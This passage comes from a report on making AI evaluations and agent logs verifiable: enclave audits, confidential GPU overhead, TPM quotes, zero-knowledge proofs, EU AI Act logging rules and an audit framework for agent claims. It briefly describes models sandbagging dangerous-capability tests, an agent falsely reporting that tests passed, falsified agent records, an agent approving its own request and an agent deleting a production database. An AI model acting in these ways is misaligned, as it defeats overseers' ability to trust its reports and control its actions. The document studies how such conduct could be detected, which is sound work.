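| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

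The paper's conclusion gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU. That figure compares the wrong columns:

2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7 (ordinary processor against GPU)

5.80 / 2.61 ≈ 2.2 (enclave against ordinary processor)

5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48 (enclave against GPU)

The audit cost about 48 times as much as the same work on a GPU. A benchmark of a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU.

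Little of this gap comes from the protection itself. The enclave produced tokens only 10 per cent more slowly than the ordinary processor with the same number of cores. It cost twice as much because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine twice as large, and the rest of the gap comes from running without a GPU.

The quantised model scored about the same outside the enclave, so the enclave did not cause the lower accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the GPU's higher precision and a different context size, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. The model also lost many points because the scoring software could not read some of its replies. Among the replies the software could read, the model's accuracy in the enclave was 57.4 per cent, which implies that about one reply in ten was unreadable.

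### Audits on protected GPUs

Nvidia's H100 processor, released before the prototype, extends an enclave to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues left its use for later work and expected a production system to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected inference.

Later measurements suggest a much smaller overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts it below 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also finds protected inference workable on one H100, but warns against planning with a single overhead figure because the overhead depends on the model.

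*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that, for a model with 229 billion parameters on Nvidia's newer B200, the overhead was about 1.5 per cent with four GPUs and 3 per cent with eight. With badly configured software, it was 30 to 40 per cent. Protection encrypts the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU, and each command takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the software bundled all the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent.

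Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low overhead figures. They measured only speed, assumed the hardware was secure, and did not count the time needed for attestation or for starting the enclave. Their results still supersede the claim in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the main limit on attested evaluations is the lack of support for multiple GPUs. However, all eight GPUs were in one machine, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread across several machines.

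Auditors have begun to use such hardware on commercial models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute took part in an early trial in 2024. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that an open-source model, used in place of Anthropic's own, answered questions from a biology dataset in an H100 enclave. The model was GPT-2 and the data were public, so neither party had a secret to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed its central goal for this reason.

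*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a test that ran private prompts on a model with private weights. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied the prompts. The test ran in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud, with the evaluation institute AVERI as a partner. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in a second test, which used private prompts meant to draw out content that is harmful in Singapore.

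Newer designs also sign more of what affects a reply. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the attestation of a reply covers the model, the inputs, the system prompt and the output, with a nonce from the verifier. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A provider that quietly changed the system prompt would fail the check, even if the hash of the weights stayed the same.

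Some large models cannot yet run inside an enclave because, as Anthropic points out, their specialised processors do not fully support this protection. Anthropic is exploring a small trusted program that would load and run these models instead.

### A faithful run of a flawed test

If the seller's model passes its 98 per cent test in a well-built enclave and every signature verifies, the hospital knows that a specific program ran specific test code on a specific model, but several other things could still be wrong.

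If the test code counts an empty reply as "urgent", the enclave will still report the inflated score. Such a fault is harder to find because the questions are secret. The hospital sees only their hash, so it can't notice that all the messages came from one clinic or that a third of the labels are wrong. Someone the hospital trusts, and who doesn't depend on the seller, has to read the code and the questions before the test.

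The tested model may also differ from the one in use. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model M and use the attestation to convince others that auditing M_q, the quantised version, was a valid approximation. But the attestation proves only where M_q came from, so someone still has to test whether the two behave alike. The paper's evidence on this is mixed. Among readable replies, the 4-bit and 8-bit models scored similarly on MMLU, at 56.2 and 57.5 per cent. For toxicity, the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit models gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies in 500. Schnabl and colleagues think this might indicate that quantisation hardly matters, but the counts are too small to establish this, since 12 toxic replies in 500 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1.4 and 4.1 per cent. If protected GPUs have enough memory, the simplest solution is to audit the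 version that customers will use.

A seller can also repeat the test until the model gets lucky. Take a model that really catches only 97 per cent of urgent messages, and a test with 500 of them. To pass, it may miss at most 10, and by chance it will manage this about 11 per cent of the time. If the seller gets ten attempts with fresh messages, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.115)^10 ≈ 0.70.

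All ten runs would be genuine, and so would the attestation that the seller shows the hospital.

The design lets an honest auditor count the attempts, because each enclave has new keys and shuts down after its run, so the auditor has to encrypt the questions again every time. But the machine's operator may be able to stop a bad result from leaving the enclave and blame the network. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block the service. Their protocol publishes an attestation when the enclave starts, before the auditor sends anything. If the auditor waits until that attestation is in the log, it works like a registered test plan, and an enclave that started but never reported a result will be noticeable.

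The last problem is that attestation can't detect a model that underperforms on purpose. On tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, the developer benefits from a low score. If the model recognises the test questions, it can answer them badly, and its weights will have the same hash during the test and afterwards. Keeping the questions secret helps somewhat, because the developer can't train the model to recognise those exact questions. The auditor's code could also examine the weights inside the enclave, but the prototype only scored replies.

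### An agent's record tied to a hardware quote

Attestation could also strengthen AI agents' logs. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores measurements of the computer's software and, on request, produces a signed list of them called a quote. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes attaching a quote to the signed record of an agent's action. This would add evidence of what software the machine was running to the record of what the agent did and who authorised it.

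To join them, the machine hashes the recorded outcome and puts the hash into the quote with a fresh nonce. One of the TPM's registers holds a measurement of the model. Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Correct software and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different model measurement | Contested: the signature is valid but the register doesn't match |
| An old quote in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
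| A false outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

All four came out as Sokolov had planned, but the experiment used no protected hardware. A program imitated the TPM, the agent's record was synthetic, and a made-up value stood in for the hash of a model. The verifier was a minimal substitute and did not check a manufacturer's certificate. Sokolov states these limits and claims only to have shown that the parts fit together. In his preprint he offers the data on request, so outsiders can't yet repeat the run from public files.

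The method could have exposed the falsified version of aider in the *Hearsay* experiment. If a TPM had measured aider's code before the run, the modified version would have produced a different register value and the verdict "contested". But SWE-agent lost tool calls without any modification, so its quote would have matched the reference value. Sokolov's prototype measures neither program, because its registers cover only the machine's simulated start-up and the stand-in for the model.

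A quote also doesn't let a third party reproduce the agent's output. A language model's output is often partly random, and even with the same random seed, GPUs can add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. The quote ties one recorded outcome to one state of the machine, which is enough to stop someone from swapping the outcome later.

### When the owner attacks the machine

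All these signatures depend on keys inside the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protection around them. These attacks require some physical access to the machine:

| Attack | Published | Affected platforms | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD released firmware updates |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD said that physical attacks of this kind are outside what the products are designed to resist |
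| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX | Intel gave the same reply |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and through them Nvidia's protected GPUs | Intel and AMD gave the same reply |

TEE.fail matters most for audits because it exposed the keys that sign attestations. A seller with such a key could sign a report about an enclave that never existed, and the hospital's verifier would accept it. The attacks did not target AWS Nitro, but Nitro customers have to trust Amazon both to vouch for the hardware and to run the data centre.

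A machine's location therefore matters as much as its chip. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may choose to trust only machines in a secure place. An auditor should run the test on its own premises or at a cloud company with no stake in the result. The Gemini test fell short of that standard because Google's cloud hosted the evaluation of Google's own model. Nothing suggests that anyone interfered, but the enclave was supposed to remove the need to ask whether anyone had.

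When a manufacturer fixes a flaw, verifiers can refuse machines with the old firmware, because the measurement covers the firmware. An auditor can also repeat the test on hardware from two manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break both to fake matching results. A thief could still steal the model weights or the test questions by breaking only one.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof removes the chip's manufacturer from the list of parties to trust. The developer publishes a short mathematical proof that a model with a certain hash gave a certain output, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to benchmarks:

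1. Software translates the model f with weights W into a long list of arithmetic conditions and derives two keys from it: Setup(f, W) → (pk, vk). The proving key pk is large and the verification key vk is small.
2. The developer runs the model in the usual way on each test input x and gets the output y.
3. The developer computes a proof, Prove(pk, W, x, y) → π, which reveals y and the hash H(W) but not W.
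4. Anyone can check each π with vk, confirm that H(W) is always the same, and calculate the score.

Checking is quick, but producing the proofs takes a great deal of computation:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 715 kilobytes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 megabytes |
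| LSTM, an older kind of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 gigabytes |
| nanoGPT, a very small modern language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 219 gigabytes |

Each token a language model generates needs a separate proof. At 46 minutes per proof, proving a 100-token reply from nanoGPT would take one machine more than three days, although several machines can share the work. The Llama model in the enclave has 32,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT.

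Faster methods soon followed. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their zkLLM system could prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving one-token answers to 500 multiple-choice questions would take up to 125 hours, while an ordinary GPU answers them in minutes. Using a protected GPU adds only a few per cent to that time, so the enclave remains far faster for large language models.

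South and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by proving only some of a model's answers after its release. The provider replies at once, and customers later demand proofs for a random sample. If the provider secretly used another model for a share s of its answers, the chance that k random challenges expose it is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If the provider replaced 5 per cent of answers, 60 challenges would expose it about 95 per cent of the time, and it would have to compute only those 60 proofs. The method needs some tolerance for rounding, because the proof uses a quantised version of the calculation.

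Zero-knowledge proofs have a disadvantage for secret tests because the developer needs the questions to compute the proof, whereas an enclave can keep them from the developer. Such a proof is also "only as useful as the evaluation itself", as South and colleagues write. A developer could train on the questions and then correctly prove a perfect score.

The method already suits small models such as the bank's credit-scoring model, a logistic regression. This model needs about as little arithmetic as the linear one in the table, so proving its decisions on all 1,000 loans might take about two minutes. In the basic version, everyone who checks the proofs also sees the customers' loan records used as inputs. To keep the records private, the bank would need a further proof that calculates the fairness ratio from hidden records, and an auditor would have to read that calculation's code to see which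 groups it compares.

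## The EU AI Act: the duty to keep logs and the legal weight of signatures

The bank's credit-scoring model falls under the EU AI Act because the Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The company that develops such a model (the "provider") and the bank that uses it (the "deployer") will both have to keep its logs. The Act does not require anyone to sign those logs, chain them or give an outsider a copy. A separate EU law, eIDAS, determines what a signature adds to a log used as evidence in court.

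### When the duties begin

None of the logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before then. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to the wording of the logging rules.

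If a system is already in use when the rules start to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. A bank that introduces a model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to log anything. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Commission can also limit the logging duties for certain products if existing product law protects people equally well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to decide which products qualify.

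### What the system must record

Article 12 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that they can log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in its online guide to the Act, the log has to cover events that help people notice risks and substantial changes, follow the system's performance after its sale, and monitor its daily operation.

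The Act lists required log fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The developer of a credit-scoring model, by contrast, has to work out which events are relevant. One developer might log every applicant's data and score, and another only the time and the model's version. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

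Article 12 also requires only that the system be able to keep logs. A bank that switches the log off probably breaks the law only if the developer's instructions tell it to leave the log on, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. An AI agent does not become high-risk just by acting on its own. The Act mostly classifies systems by their use, so the developer of the coding agent that deleted a production database would probably have had no duty under Article 12.

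### Where the Act does require a signature

The articles on logs do not mention signatures, hash chains or a record kept by an independent party. The closest provision is the cybersecurity rule in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. A court might extend this to intruders who edit the log, but a developer who edits its own log is not an unauthorised third party.

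Annex IV of the Act requires a system's technical documentation to include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. An ink signature is enough. "All" arguably includes failed tests, so a seller who ran six tests in March should have six signed reports on file. The file is for the authorities and any outside assessor, and the hospital has no right under the Act to see it. Small and mid-sized companies can use a simplified form, which the Commission has to design, and this form might not require every report.

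A requirement for tamper evidence could still arrive through technical standards. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that its system meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Two standards on AI logging are nearly finished:

- **ISO/IEC 24970**, the international one, has been at stage 50.20 since 28 August 2026. In ISO's numbering, this stage begins an eight-week final vote.
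- **prEN 18229-1**, the European one, had the status "Under Approval" on 29 September 2026.

Zhao had no access to either text, so it remains unclear whether they require signatures or chains. A draft from an IETF working group on the identity of AI agents requires tamper-evident audit records, but it creates no legal duty. The Commission must also write guidelines on the logging rules and could recommend tamper evidence in them.

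### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they each control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Providers must also keep the technical documentation, including the signed test reports, for ten years after the system goes on the market.

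Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. A rejected applicant may learn only a year later that the bank treated other people differently, and by then the developer could have deleted its log after the six-month minimum. An authority could argue that six months is not appropriate for a system whose decisions affect people for years, but the Act does not specify a longer period.

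The condition about control creates another gap, because a developer whose logs are stored by a cloud company may argue that it does not control them. Article 25 requires the developer to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act, and that contract should cover the logs.

### Who may demand the logs

A provider must give competent authorities access to the logs it controls when they make a reasoned request. If the provider is based outside the EU, the authorities can ask the provider's representative in the Union. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate. Market surveillance authorities can also obtain the training and testing data, which they would need to recompute a result such as the credit model's gender check. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documents through these authorities.

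The European Union has given the Commission's AI Office wider powers over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Its officials may enter business premises, copy data and seal records. The Office can also order a company to retain data, and impose penalties for each day the company refuses an inspection. A copy taken during an inspection can serve as a checkpoint for the company's log.

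The Act deters false and incomplete records mainly through these inspections and fines. Companies that give authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies. The deterrent depends on somebody discovering the omission, and an inspector who sees only the company's own log will find that as difficult as any other auditor would.

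Private parties have much weaker rights. Article 86 entitles a rejected loan applicant to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision, but does not mention the log. To see the log, an auditor hired by the applicant would need the bank's consent, a court order or a right under some other law.

### Certificates from notified bodies

A notified body is an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products or systems before their sale. Most developers of systems for Annex III uses never deal with one, because biometrics is the only one of those uses that may need an outside assessment. The developer of the credit-scoring model therefore checks its own work and signs a declaration of conformity. For products such as medical devices, any outside assessment that product law already requires will cover the AI requirements too.

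A certificate under the Act states that the notified body has examined the system's technical documentation and found that the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, including the ability to log events. It does not certify that the log entries the system later writes are accurate.

Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate lasts up to five years for Annex I products and up to four for Annex III uses, and the notified body can extend it after a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44*, these rules apply from 2 August 2026. The postponement did not change that date, which is more than a year before the requirements that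 a certificate covers take effect.

A notified body can also lose its own approval. Article 36 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, sets out the procedure. The body must tell its customers within ten days, and the national authority must report within three months on how the loss affects the body's certificates. The authority must also order the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued.

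A conformity certificate and a verifiable credential have almost opposite strengths:

| | Conformity certificate | Verifiable credential |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A body that a member state has approved | Anyone |
| Claim | The system meets the Act's requirements | Whatever the issuer states, such as one test result |
| Link to the system | Identifying data, with no hash required | Can include the hash of the exact file |
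| Validity | At most four or five years at a time | The issuer decides, and may set no end date |
| Withdrawal | A decision with reasons and a right of appeal | A changed entry in a status list |
| Checking | A person reads it and may ask the body | Software can do it in seconds |
| Failed assessments | The body has to report a refusal | The holder can withhold a bad result |

The last row shows the certificate's main advantage. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies* lists refusals, suspensions and withdrawals among the events that a notified body must report to its national authority. Under Annex VII, a provider must also declare that it has not made the same application to another body. A developer that fails with one assessor therefore can't quietly try the next, as the bank could with test houses.

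Four years is a long time for a certificate to cover a model that its developer may update every month. The provider must report changes that could affect compliance, but a customer with the certificate can't check whether the model on the server is the one the body examined.

A notified body is free to issue its certificate as a credential as well, with a hash and a status entry. Since 2024, eIDAS has recognised signed electronic statements about the attributes of a person or an object, which could include an AI system. Such a statement from a qualified provider has the same legal effect as a lawfully issued paper one.

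### What a court presumes about a seal

The eIDAS regulation dates from 2014, and the EU amended it in 2024. It covers "trust services" such as electronic signatures and timestamps. A person signs, while a company or other organisation uses a seal, which is technically also a digital signature. "Qualified" services come from providers that pass an audit at least every two years and appear on a national list. In return, courts throughout the EU have to presume certain facts about the data, which means that they accept those facts until the other side disproves them:

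| Qualified service | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| Electronic seal | The data come from the named organisation and nobody has changed them |
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate and nobody has changed the data since |
| Electronic ledger (added in 2024) | The records are in the correct order in time and nobody has changed them |

None of these presumptions covers whether the content of the data is true. A qualified seal on the falsified aider record from the *Hearsay* experiment would have given the invented test results no legal support.

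A court cannot reject a seal, timestamp or ledger merely because it is electronic or unqualified. But a party that relies on an unqualified one has to prove by other means, perhaps with an expert witness, what the court would presume from a qualified one. This burden applies to most tools that developers now use for AI. A hash chain on a company's own server is not a qualified ledger, however well it works, because a qualified ledger has to be created and managed by a qualified provider. The Agent Flight Recorder's hashes on a public blockchain don't meet that condition either.

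Presumptions can also be wrong. DigiNotar, whose systems produced the false certificate for Google, was a registered issuer of qualified certificates under the law that preceded eIDAS.

### A sealed log in a dispute

Suppose a patient with chest pain writes to the hospital on 5 March 2029. Nobody calls back until the next day, and the patient suffers lasting harm. The hospital pays compensation and sues the seller of the model, claiming the model rated the message as routine. The seller produces its log, in which the entry for 09:14 reads "urgent, alert sent". The seller's software had put a qualified seal and a qualified timestamp on the whole day's log at midnight.

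| Question | What the court may presume | What the seller still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the seller's log? | Yes | Nothing, unless the hospital shows, for example, that someone stole the key |
| Has anyone changed it? | Not since midnight | That nobody changed the entry in the almost 15 hours before |
| When did the software write the entry? | By midnight | That it did so at 09:14 |
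| Is the log complete? | Nothing | That no entry is missing, such as a later correction |
| Did the model rate the message as urgent? | Nothing | That the entry is true, for instance by running the same model on the message again |
| Did the hospital receive the alert? | Nothing | Delivery, for instance from the network operator's records |

The hospital's best reply would be a sealed log from its own message server showing that the model's answer arrived as "routine". The court would then presume that both logs were authentic and intact. These presumptions do not conflict, because neither covers whether the content is true, so the judge would have to decide from other evidence which log was false.

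If the seller had sealed the log only in October, after the hospital sued, the presumption of integrity would be of little use. It would cover only the time since October, and the seller could have rewritten the entry in the seven months before that. A qualified ledger that accepted each entry as soon as the software wrote it would have shortened that gap to seconds.

By October, the hospital may no longer have a log to reply with. The six-month minimum for entries from 5 March ends on 5 September, so the hospital could have deleted its copy, believing that it was following the rules. It would do better to keep its logs for as long as patients can bring claims, if data protection law allows this.

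## One claim about an agent's emails, tested against three sets of records

In the lawsuit between the hospital and the seller, nobody had agreed beforehand which records would settle how the model rated the patient's message. Zhao proposes that an organisation should decide which records would settle a claim about an AI agent before making the claim. In the example, a firm's agent reads, summarises and emails the documents in one folder. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Yet the agent emails a document to press@example.net on 6 March 2026 after only a confirmation in its chat window.

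Zhao invented the case and its records for teaching, and nobody ran an agent. The case continues a scenario from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have.

### Rewriting the firm's claim

The firm's sentence does not define approval, give a period or name a record that could prove it wrong. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and a decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

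The firm in the example uses OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access. An authorisation server issues each permission, called a grant, as a signed token. The rewritten claim looks like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy | P-7, version 3: a grant must cover each external email with an attachment and name the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
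| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log; the authorisation server's log of grants; the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | **Contradicted** if the records establish that one such email broke the policy. **Supported** if they cover every such email and each one conformed. **Undecidable** otherwise. |

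The new claim is narrower than the old one. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential memo into the body of a message without breaking P-7. It also allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. An auditor who finds this claim supported has not confirmed the firm's original sentence, so the audit report should print both versions.

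If the firm could choose the terms after reading the records, it would choose the ones that suit it. It could get a better verdict from the same records by counting the confirmation in the chat window as an approval, or by starting the period on 7 March. Because the firm can read its own logs before the auditor arrives, agreeing on the terms in April is rather late. A February timestamp on version 3 of the policy would be better.

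### Five states of the evidence

In the first case, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the agent's task involves one outside lawyer. The configuration shows what the agent could do in March but not what it did, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true.

The other four states each concern one email:

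| Email | Agent's log | Log of grants | Gateway's log | Finding for this email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | The user Alvarez approved g-5531 for this recipient and attachment | Delivery to the same recipient, with the same hash | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | Contains a chat confirmation under Alvarez's name, but no grant | Complete, with no grant that covers the email | Delivery to an external address, with the same hash | Broke the policy |
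| tx-31 | Names no grant and lacks the identifier that links records | Lost for that hour | Not described | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | No entry, though the log's signature and hash chain verify | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

For tx-19, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14 and the gateway logged the delivery a second later. These three separately written records agree, but they cover only one email. To settle the claim about all of March, the auditor still has to match every other delivery to a grant.

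Tx-23 contradicts the March claim. A chat confirmation shows only that the agent's own software recorded an event under somebody's account. *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), a draft that an IETF working group has since adopted, states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and requires a grant from the authorisation server to back them. Alvarez may well have wanted to send the document, but the firm's policy required a grant and there was none.

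The missing grant for tx-31 may have been in the lost part of the log, so an auditor who reported a violation could be wrong. Nian and colleagues describe the same problem for a single action. If a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide whether the action complied, however many other events the log holds. Zhao would report the loss of the log as a separate finding about record-keeping. A buyer should go further, and could make the loss itself a breach of contract. Otherwise, a firm that loses the log for an hour that included a violation gets a finding of "undecidable" instead of "contradicted".

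In the last set of records, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which, so the verdict on that email is undecidable.

By this logic, the firm lost the verdict because it logged tx-23 honestly, and it would have done better to leave the entry out of the agent's log. The gateway would then have shown a delivery from a shared account with no grant, and nothing would have proved that the agent sent it. Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each email, which would remove the advantage of leaving one out.

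### What exactly did the person approve?

To satisfy P-7, the approval has to cover the arguments that determine the effect, here the recipient and the attachment. A grant that only allows the agent to send email would not be enough, because Alvarez could approve a letter to the outside lawyer and the agent could send another file to a newspaper under the same permission.

The minimum audit fields in Kasselman's draft include the requested action but not its arguments, so a log could follow the draft and still not show whether the claim is true. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record that fixes the exact bytes of the request before the agent sends it, and a second record with a hash of the request actually sent. The proposal is an individual draft from one vendor.

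Even an exact match between hashes does not prove what Alvarez saw. If the agent's software produced the preview, it could display one document and request approval for the hash of another, and all three logs would still agree. They would also agree if Alvarez approved the right file without opening it. Zhao accepts that no record in the case can show what Alvarez understood.

Zhao argues that asking people to approve every email individually may encourage them to click without reading, and that an auditor can check a grant for a limited batch just as well as individual approvals.

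### Why a signed log cannot prove that nothing is missing

Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, a and b, both with valid grants. Two histories fit this log:

- **First history:** the agent sent a and b.
- **Second history:** the agent sent a, b and c. Nobody approved c, and the agent did not log it.

The claim is true in the first history and false in the second. An auditor who reads only the agent's log and the log of grants sees the same records either way. If R(h) stands for the records in history h and V for the rule that turns records into a verdict, then

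R(h₁) = R(h₂), and therefore V(R(h₁)) = V(R(h₂)).

The rule has to give the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second, and "contradicted" in the first. Zhao calls a rule sound if it never gives either of these verdicts wrongly, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" here.

The same argument applies to any agent and any log. If the audited party could always have added a violating action without changing the independent records, no sound rule can count the claim as supported.

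Cryptography doesn't help because the log is byte-for-byte identical in both histories, so its signature, hash chain and checkpoint are identical too. For a similar reason, the hash chain in the *Hearsay* experiment passed verification for every falsified record.

A gateway's log can distinguish the two histories because it contains c only in the second, but this works only if every email has to pass through the gateway. An agent that can open a private webmail account in a browser could send c without leaving an entry, and the auditor would again be unable to tell the histories apart. Zhao therefore presents independent coverage as necessary for support and does not claim that it is sufficient.

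### One email against all of March

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. The auditor needs one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete log of grants with no grant for that email. The claim is then false in every history that fits the records, no matter how many other emails are missing.

To support the claim, the auditor has to match every email in March to a grant and rule out any emails missing from the records. If the gateway lists 400 deliveries, the auditor has to match all 400 and have good reason to believe that there were no others.

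A claim is harder to refute when the violation is the absence of something. P-7 requires a grant, so the auditor needs a complete log to show that none existed. If the policy had forbidden emails to newspapers, proof that the agent sent the email delivered to press@example.net would have been enough.

### What changes if the assumptions fail

Zhao's proofs assume that the independent writers record accurately, that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and, for the verdict on tx-23, that the log of grants is complete. Relaxing these assumptions cannot make an undecidable claim decidable, because it only adds to the histories that fit the same records, but it can make the other two verdicts wrong.

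The model assumes that the independent writers are accurate. If the gateway fails to log some deliveries, an auditor may find the claim supported when it is false. An auditor may also find a true claim contradicted if the gateway attributes a colleague's email to the agent. The model also treats every approval from a signed-in account as the owner's. An agent that can operate Alvarez's open browser session could therefore approve its own request, and the three records would still match, as they do for tx-19.

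The three records are also only partly independent, because they all come from the same firm. The identity team exports the log of grants, and the IT department exports the gateway's log. These records are useful to a manager checking on the team that runs the agent, but a customer who distrusts the whole firm would want a record from outside it. Recipients' mail servers hold such records. The auditor can't search them all but could ask a few recipients for their copies of the emails, much as financial auditors ask a company's bank to confirm a balance.

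The weakest assumption is that **the audited party never invents an action**. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reported "All tests pass" although its session log contained no test run. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described human colleagues who falsified records.

Zhao's rule accepts approvals only from the authorisation server, so an invented approval does no damage. But if the agent's log recorded a failed attempt to send an email as a success, the auditor would find no grant for it and wrongly declare the claim contradicted. For tx-23, the gateway's entry proves that somebody sent the email, and only the sender's identity depends on the agent's log. Auditors can avoid the problem by requiring a gateway entry that identifies the agent before they report a violation.

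Classifying tx-23 as a violation assumes that the log of grants is complete. If the log has gaps in the relevant period, tx-23 becomes undecidable, like tx-31. The firm could still settle the matter by producing the signed token, if one ever existed. Such gaps don't create false support for the claim, because a missing grant leaves an email unmatched.

Real logs do have gaps. In September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's monitoring software left the logs of several services incomplete, and some of the data cannot be recovered, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the affected services included Entra, which manages customers' identities and permissions. Microsoft said the fault did not result from an attack. A customer whose agent sent an email at the time might have been unable to show whether anyone had approved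 it.

### The same method for other claims

Zhao applies the method to five more claims that companies commonly make:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Records of its runs identify the same model, tools and controls as those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is logged." | The log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every relevant action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
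| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy's text and version, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Whether it obeyed rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures, a checkpoint that another party holds, and a record that the agent does not write | Events that no second record covers |
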